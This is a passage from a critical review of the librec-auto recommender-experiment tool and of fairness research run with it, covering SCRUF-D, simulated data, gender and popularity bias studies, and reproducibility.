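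But the fairness metrics in the 2021 paper are all written in Java, where the old limits largely remain. They need binary values, and all the metrics in a study have to use the same user or item feature. Sonboli and Burke acknowledge that the new capability is not fully realized. Researchers who want to study fairness for users and items together have to write at least some of the metrics themselves.

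### Several definitions of fairness at once

Burke's group later took up the problem in a system called SCRUF-D (Social Choice for Recommendation Under Fairness – Dynamic). In 2024, Aird, Farastu and colleagues argued in *Dynamic Fairness-aware Recommendation Through Multi-agent Social Choice* that different groups may need different definitions of fairness. For example, a news service might want its coverage to represent rural and urban areas fairly over time, but want a range of political views in the headlines every day, and one metric can't capture both goals.

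SCRUF-D gives each concern its own "agent", a small set of functions unrelated to language-model AI agents. One function measures how fair recent recommendations have been to the group, another measures how well the group's items suit the current user, and a third ranks the items. When a user arrives, an allocation step decides which agents take part. A choice step then combines their rankings with the recommender's, using methods from social choice, the theory of voting and collective decisions.

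Aird, Štefancová and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice for Heterogeneous Fairness in Recommendation*, tested this with three agents on microlending data from 4,005 lenders. One agent wanted a loan of over $5,000 near the top of each list. Another sought equal utility, allowing for group size, for loans from countries with low funding rates. The third wanted 20% of all recommendations to come from neglected sectors. They compared three ways of allocating agents:

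- **Least Fair** picks the agent whose group has fared worst.
- **Lottery** picks one at random, favoring groups that have fared badly and suit the user.
- **Weighted** includes every agent that has not reached its target, with more weight for those the lottery would favor.

Least Fair produced very fair results but lost accuracy, because it ignored what the user liked. Adding a fixed bonus to the scores of protected items was the best way to combine the rankings. It scored more than 0.9 out of 1 on a combined fairness measure, with no noticeable loss of accuracy. Voting methods that used only the order of the items did less well on fairness. Adding a bonus also worked best on MovieLens, with agents for films by women, films not in English and films from before 1990.

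This is good evidence that several definitions of fairness can work together, but not that these were the right ones. Aird and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the metrics without fully consulting the people affected. All three agents represented groups of providers, so combining provider-side and consumer-side fairness remained untested. *Robin Burke on Social Choice for Fair Recommendations*, a 2026 commentary, adds that someone still has to decide which concerns get an agent and how to combine them, and that a different voting rule can change the outcome.

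Research of this kind also needs data with several protected features, and few public data sets have them. *Data Generation via Latent Factor Simulation for Fairness-aware Re-ranking* (Stefancova, All and colleagues, 2024) describes LAFS, a tool that generates artificial recommendation lists. It gives each simulated item a random set of features, some of them protected, and each simulated user a set of preferences. It adds random variation to both, multiplies them to get ratings, and can subtract a penalty from the ratings of protected items to imitate bias. The top-rated items from a random selection form each user's list, which a re-ranker can then reorder.

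Researchers can then vary one thing at a time, such as the size of the protected group or the strength of the bias. They can also switch partway through from users who like the protected items to users who don't, to see how well a re-ranker handles the change. But the simulation doesn't make some items more popular than others, and it assumes that protected features are independent of each other, which Stefancova and colleagues found to be false in some real data. They know of no established way to check whether a result on simulated lists will hold for a real recommender.

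## What experiments, outside tests and the record of use show

Since at least 2019, Burke, Mansoury, Sonboli and their collaborators have published studies of bias run with librec-auto. These studies show what the tool can do, but they are weaker evidence that it would work as well for other researchers, because its developers know its faults and how to avoid them.

### Early studies of gender and popularity

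Lin, Sonboli and colleagues (2019), in *Crank up the volume*, investigated whether recommenders exaggerate the tastes they learn from. They used MovieLens 1M and kept only action and romance movies and 1,259 frequent raters, 278 of them women. Action movies made up 72% of the men's ratings and 50% of the women's. Their measure, bias disparity, is the relative change in a genre's share between what people rated and what the system recommended to them:

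(share of recommendations − share of ratings) / share of ratings

If action went from 50% of women's ratings to 75% of their recommendations, the score would be 0.5.

Both nearest-neighbor algorithms increased the share of action movies for everyone, including the women, who had shown no preference for them. Lin and colleagues suggest this happened because men outnumbered women, so men's ratings shaped the women's lists. Two forms of matrix factorization, BiasedMF and SVD++, instead moved the men's lists toward an even split. But their nDCG was 0.200 and 0.167, against 0.480 for a baseline that recommended the most popular movies to everyone. They may have balanced the genres because they had learned little about users' tastes.

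A similar problem affects Mansoury, Dehpanah and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Potential Factors Associated with Gender Discrimination in Collaborative Recommender Systems*. They used librec-auto to compare precision for the 4,331 men and 1,709 women in MovieLens 1M, and all four algorithms served women worse:

| Algorithm | Men | Women | Gap | Gap relative to men's precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
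| UserKNN | 0.235 | 0.162 | 0.073 | 31% |
| ItemKNN | 0.242 | 0.175 | 0.067 | 28% |
| SVD++ | 0.133 | 0.095 | 0.038 | 29% |
| ListRankMF | 0.160 | 0.118 | 0.042 | 26% |

Mansoury and colleagues concluded that the two matrix factorization methods (the last two rows) were fairer than the other two, and that SVD++ was the fairest. But the relative gaps are nearly the same for all four methods. SVD++ has a small absolute gap mostly because it is less precise for everyone.

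The women had also rated fewer movies on average, and users with more ratings got more precise lists. The number of ratings did not explain the whole difference, because UserKNN gave women less precise lists than it gave men who had rated about as many movies.

In *Addressing the Multistakeholder Impact of Popularity Bias in Recommendation Through Calibration* (2020), Abdollahpouri, Mansoury and colleagues used librec-auto to study popularity bias, the tendency to recommend popular items more often than their popularity warrants. They treated movie directors as the providers. Movies by three directors filled half of the places on the recommendation lists produced by an item-based nearest-neighbor algorithm.

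They then compared four re-rankers, each set to give about the same precision. Discrepancy Minimization put 12.7% of the movies on at least one list, compared with 7.6% for their own method, Calibrated Popularity. But Calibrated Popularity came closer to each user's usual mix of popular and obscure movies. It also kept groups of directors closer to their share of the ratings, with an average deviation of 0.128, compared with 0.278 for Discrepancy Minimization. Measuring only how much of the catalog appeared would have favored the method that did less for users and directors.

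Two of the published figures are incompatible if both cover the whole catalog. The paper reports that 87.3% of the movies appear on no recommendation list, which would make the Gini index at least 0.873, but it gives the index as 0.734. Perhaps the two measures cover different sets of movies, but a reader would need the evaluation code to find out.

### A larger experiment in 2026

*The Unfairness of Multifactorial Bias in Recommendation* (Mansoury, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study. Popular items get many ratings, and those ratings tend to be high. Mansoury and colleagues call this combination multifactorial bias and examine how it affects exposure.

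They first ran a simulation in which they changed the highest ratings of the most popular items to the lowest, for example from 5 to 1 on MovieLens. Each item kept the same number of ratings, so it lost only the advantage of high ratings. They did this for the top 1% of items, then for larger shares up to 50%, and trained BiasedMF on each version. The more items they altered, the more evenly BiasedMF spread its recommendations and the less accurate it became.

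This is good evidence that high ratings contribute to unequal exposure. But in the simulation, the users who most liked a popular item become the ones who rate it lowest, so it can't show how much exposure would change if popular items merely lost their advantage.

The remedy they tested is milder. It replaces each rating with its percentile among all the ratings of the same item:

percentile = 100 × position / (number of ratings + 1)

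A rating's position is its place when the item's ratings are sorted from lowest to highest, and equal ratings all take the last place among them. Suppose nine people have rated a hit song, two with 4 stars and seven with 5. A 4 becomes 100 × 2/10 = 20 and a 5 becomes 90. Another track has two 2s, five 3s and two 4s, so a 4 becomes 90 there. The hit averages 4.8 stars and the other track 3.0, but the hit has only a small lead in average percentile, 74 to 63.

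Mansoury and colleagues tried this with six algorithms on four data sets: books from Goodreads, movies from MovieLens, businesses from Google Local Data and restaurants from Yelp. For each user, they trained on 80% of the ratings and tested on the rest. Their grid had 60 combinations of settings for each of four algorithms and 21 for each of the other two. Burke's group built librec-auto for jobs like this one, which had 282 combinations per data set and 1,128 in all, not counting the percentile versions.

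Exposure became more even in nearly every case, with ListRankMF on Yelp as the main exception. On Goodreads, four of the algorithms also became more accurate. Elsewhere there was sometimes a trade-off, as in these two cases (all changes are relative):

| Case | nDCG | Items recommended at least once | Equality of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF, Google Local Data | −1.22% | +16.81% | +18.16% |
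| UserKNN, MovieLens | −7.61% | +48.09% | +76.18% |

Equality of exposure is 1 minus the Gini index, so a higher value means fairer exposure. WRMF, a weighted form of matrix factorization, lost almost nothing. Whether UserKNN's loss is acceptable depends on the application, though Mansoury and colleagues call such losses negligible.

The accuracy figures should be read with some caution because Mansoury and colleagues count a recommended item as correct if it is in the user's test data, whatever rating the user gave it. A movie the user rated one star therefore counts as a hit. This is a real weakness in testing a method that changes what ratings mean, because the test can't distinguish movies people liked from movies they merely watched.

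The experiments also combined percentiles with re-ranking. Re-rankers need long lists of candidates, which take more time to process. On MovieLens, Discrepancy Minimization took about 3.7 times as long with 100 candidates as with 20. With percentiles, a shorter list was often enough. Using 20 candidates from BiasedMF trained on percentiles, the re-ranker FairMatch reached an nDCG of 0.11 and put 33.5% of the movies on at least one recommendation list. With 100 candidates based on the original ratings, it reached 0.068 and 25.3%. Part of the gain in accuracy probably comes from the shorter list, since shorter lists were more accurate with the original ratings too.

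Equality of exposure in the same comparison rose eightfold, from 0.006 to 0.05, but exposure was still extremely unequal. The lists had 60,400 places, enough to show each of the 3,706 movies 16 times.

The method also needs many varied ratings. If ten people all gave a track one star, each rating would become 91, the same as if they had all given it five stars. Mansoury and colleagues acknowledge this problem and used fairly dense data to avoid it.

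The researchers published their code and data, so other laboratories can try to rerun the work. The paper does not state which version of librec-auto they used. The study also did not test the tool's group fairness metrics, because it compared items by popularity and had no protected groups of people.

### Rebuilding a study without its configuration

In 2019, Burke's group (Abdollahpouri, Mansoury, Burke and Bamshad Mobasher) reported that popularity bias was worse for people with unusual tastes in movies. Two other teams repeated the analysis with music and books and got different results. In *Reproducing Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (2024), an outside group, Daniil, Cuper and colleagues, tried to reproduce the 2019 study and find out why the results differed.

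They found public code for the music and book studies but not for the movie study. They learned from private correspondence that its authors had used librec-auto, but could not establish whether those authors had filtered the data. The tool stores a whole experiment in a file, but the file for this study was not public, so using librec-auto had not made the study reproducible.

Daniil and colleagues rebuilt the experiments in another library, Cornac, and found that much of the disagreement came from which items the system was allowed to recommend. The movie study allowed any item the user had not rated in the training data, while the music study allowed only items in the user's hidden test data. On MovieLens, the non-negative matrix factorization algorithm showed no popularity bias under the movie study's rule, with a correlation of −0.05 between an item's popularity and how often the system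 recommended it. Under the music study's rule, the correlation was 0.80.

The second figure depends little on the algorithm. If a listener has eight hidden tracks and the list has room for ten, all eight go on it whichever algorithm is used. Popular tracks are in more people's hidden data, so they appear on more lists.

The sample configuration file in the 2021 librec-auto paper has no setting for this choice. Rerunning the study in librec-auto would apply the same rule automatically, but anyone rebuilding it in other software would have to find out what LibRec does.

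Daniil and colleagues' results for UserKNN differed significantly from the original ones, even with the same data and the same rule. They think differences in tuning and implementation are the likely reasons. Every algorithm in the original study was tuned to a precision of 0.1, whereas Daniil and colleagues used default settings. The mismatch is therefore not evidence that librec-auto's results were wrong.

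The most direct test of the tool would be for an outside group to rerun a published librec-auto configuration. No such rerun is known, though a group may have done one successfully without publishing it.

### How one setting can reverse a finding

Daniil, Slokom and colleagues (2024), in *On the challenges of studying bias in Recommender Systems*, looked more closely at UserKNN, an algorithm that predicts a user's rating of an item from the ratings of users with similar taste, called "neighbors". They tested five configurations of it on five artificial data sets, using LensKit and Cornac. They made the data sets by keeping the record of who had rated which book in a real data set and replacing the ratings. In one version, the new ratings were random numbers from 1 to 10, so popular books were rated no higher on average than others.

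Popularity lift is how much more popular the recommended items are than the items a user has already rated. On the random ratings, with LensKit's default for similarity, the lift was −12.8% when a book needed a rating from at least one neighbor and +65.4% when it needed two. This setting would determine whether a researcher reported that UserKNN favors less popular books or that it has a strong popularity bias.

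Suppose only one of Ana's neighbors has rated an obscure book, and gave it a 10. If the algorithm requires only one neighbor, it predicts a very high rating and puts the book near the top of her list. A popular book has ratings from many neighbors, and if the ratings are random, their average is usually close to the middle of the scale. If the algorithm requires at least two neighbors, the obscure book drops out and books with more ratings move up.

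Another setting, minimum similarity, had an even larger effect when all users disliked popular books. LensKit's default is 0, which excludes people whose tastes are opposite to Ana's. Cornac fixes it at −1, which includes them and counts their opinions in reverse, so their dislike of a popular book becomes a reason to recommend it. The libraries also differ in which books they use to compare two people. The lift was −35.8% with LensKit's defaults for these settings and +151.7% with Cornac's.

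These data sets are deliberately extreme. On the random ratings, nDCG was never above 0.005, so the recommendations were close to useless. The effects may be smaller for a recommender that works. Daniil, Slokom and colleagues (2025) partly addressed this concern in a journal article with the same main title, which added three real data sets, two matrix factorization algorithms and a third library, Elliot. Every algorithm and every data set showed strong popularity bias in some settings and none in others.

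This is a strong argument for recording every setting, as librec-auto does. But a configuration file can only record choices that the software offers. Cornac always used a minimum of one neighbor, so a settings file for Cornac would not have mentioned that minimum. Choices built into LibRec could go unrecorded in the same way.

A shared platform can make quirks in its code harder to notice. If every laboratory used LibRec's version of UserKNN, their results would agree, and researchers could mistake the effect of a quirk for a well-confirmed finding. They therefore need to check important results in a second library.

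### Use and upkeep

There are no figures for how many students used the tool in the Eindhoven and Boulder courses, which date from 2021 or earlier, or for how many researchers used it elsewhere. The University of Colorado's record of the 2021 paper by Sonboli and colleagues gives an undated count of eight citations. That count probably understates the tool's use, because the 2026 study by Mansoury and colleagues cites the 2018 demonstration paper and the 2019 workshop paper instead, and Daniil's group learned only through private correspondence that the 2019 movie study had used the tool.

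The project appears to be small, judging by its code repository. Ecosyste.ms' *that-recsys-lab / librec-auto*, in a snapshot from about June 2024, lists 535 sets of changes by 15 people. The repository had 27 stars, which users give to projects they like or want to follow, and other users had made eight copies of it. The most recent change was made about eight months before the snapshot, in late 2023. The snapshot can't show whether work resumed afterwards.

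The Python Package Index has version 0.2.8, the one in Sonboli and colleagues' 2021 paper, and later releases up to at least 0.2.13. The version numbers don't show when the last release came out. The list of algorithms in librec-auto's manual is dated September 15, 2020. It includes simple baselines such as random guessing, so the total of more than 70 algorithms overstates how many serious competitors a new method would face.

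A lack of new releases doesn't stop existing studies from running, and it keeps librec-auto's defaults from changing. The risk is that the other software librec-auto needs continues to change. Mansoury's 2026 paper is evidence that one of the original developers could still use the tool for a large study, but it doesn't show how hard the tool would be for a new user to install.

### Other tools since 2021

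librec-auto includes re-rankers and fairness metrics for consumers and providers. In 2021, Sonboli and colleagues wrote that "no other existing library has these capacities." They compared it with several libraries, including LensKit, Surprise, RecBole and Microsoft Recommenders. They also expected to add algorithms from Microsoft's collection of 31, which had almost no overlap with LibRec's. An experimenter would call them through a short script, and librec-auto would still handle the data and the evaluation.

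The claim that librec-auto is unique no longer holds for some of its parts. LensKit's 2026.1 release includes FA\*IR, one of librec-auto's seven re-rankers. LensKit-Auto, which dates from 2023, searches for good settings as librec-auto does. According to *New LensKit-Auto brings TPE, DeepCAVE and new LensKit Core features*, it also chooses the algorithm, which librec-auto does not, and can combine several trained models into one.

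LensKit-Auto was also under active development in 2026. In May, Intelligent Systems Group's *lenskit auto update* (2026) announced a new version with thoroughly revised documentation. Four students had worked on it over the year, so LensKit-Auto depends partly on student labor, as librec-auto did.

Neither addition to the LensKit family replaces all of librec-auto's fairness tools. One provides a single re-ranker, while librec-auto lets researchers compare seven. The other automates the search for an accurate model but doesn't measure whether women get worse recommendations than men. A researcher who wants those functions in one configuration file still has a reason to use librec-auto, but would be wise to rerun a small published study first to check that the installation works.
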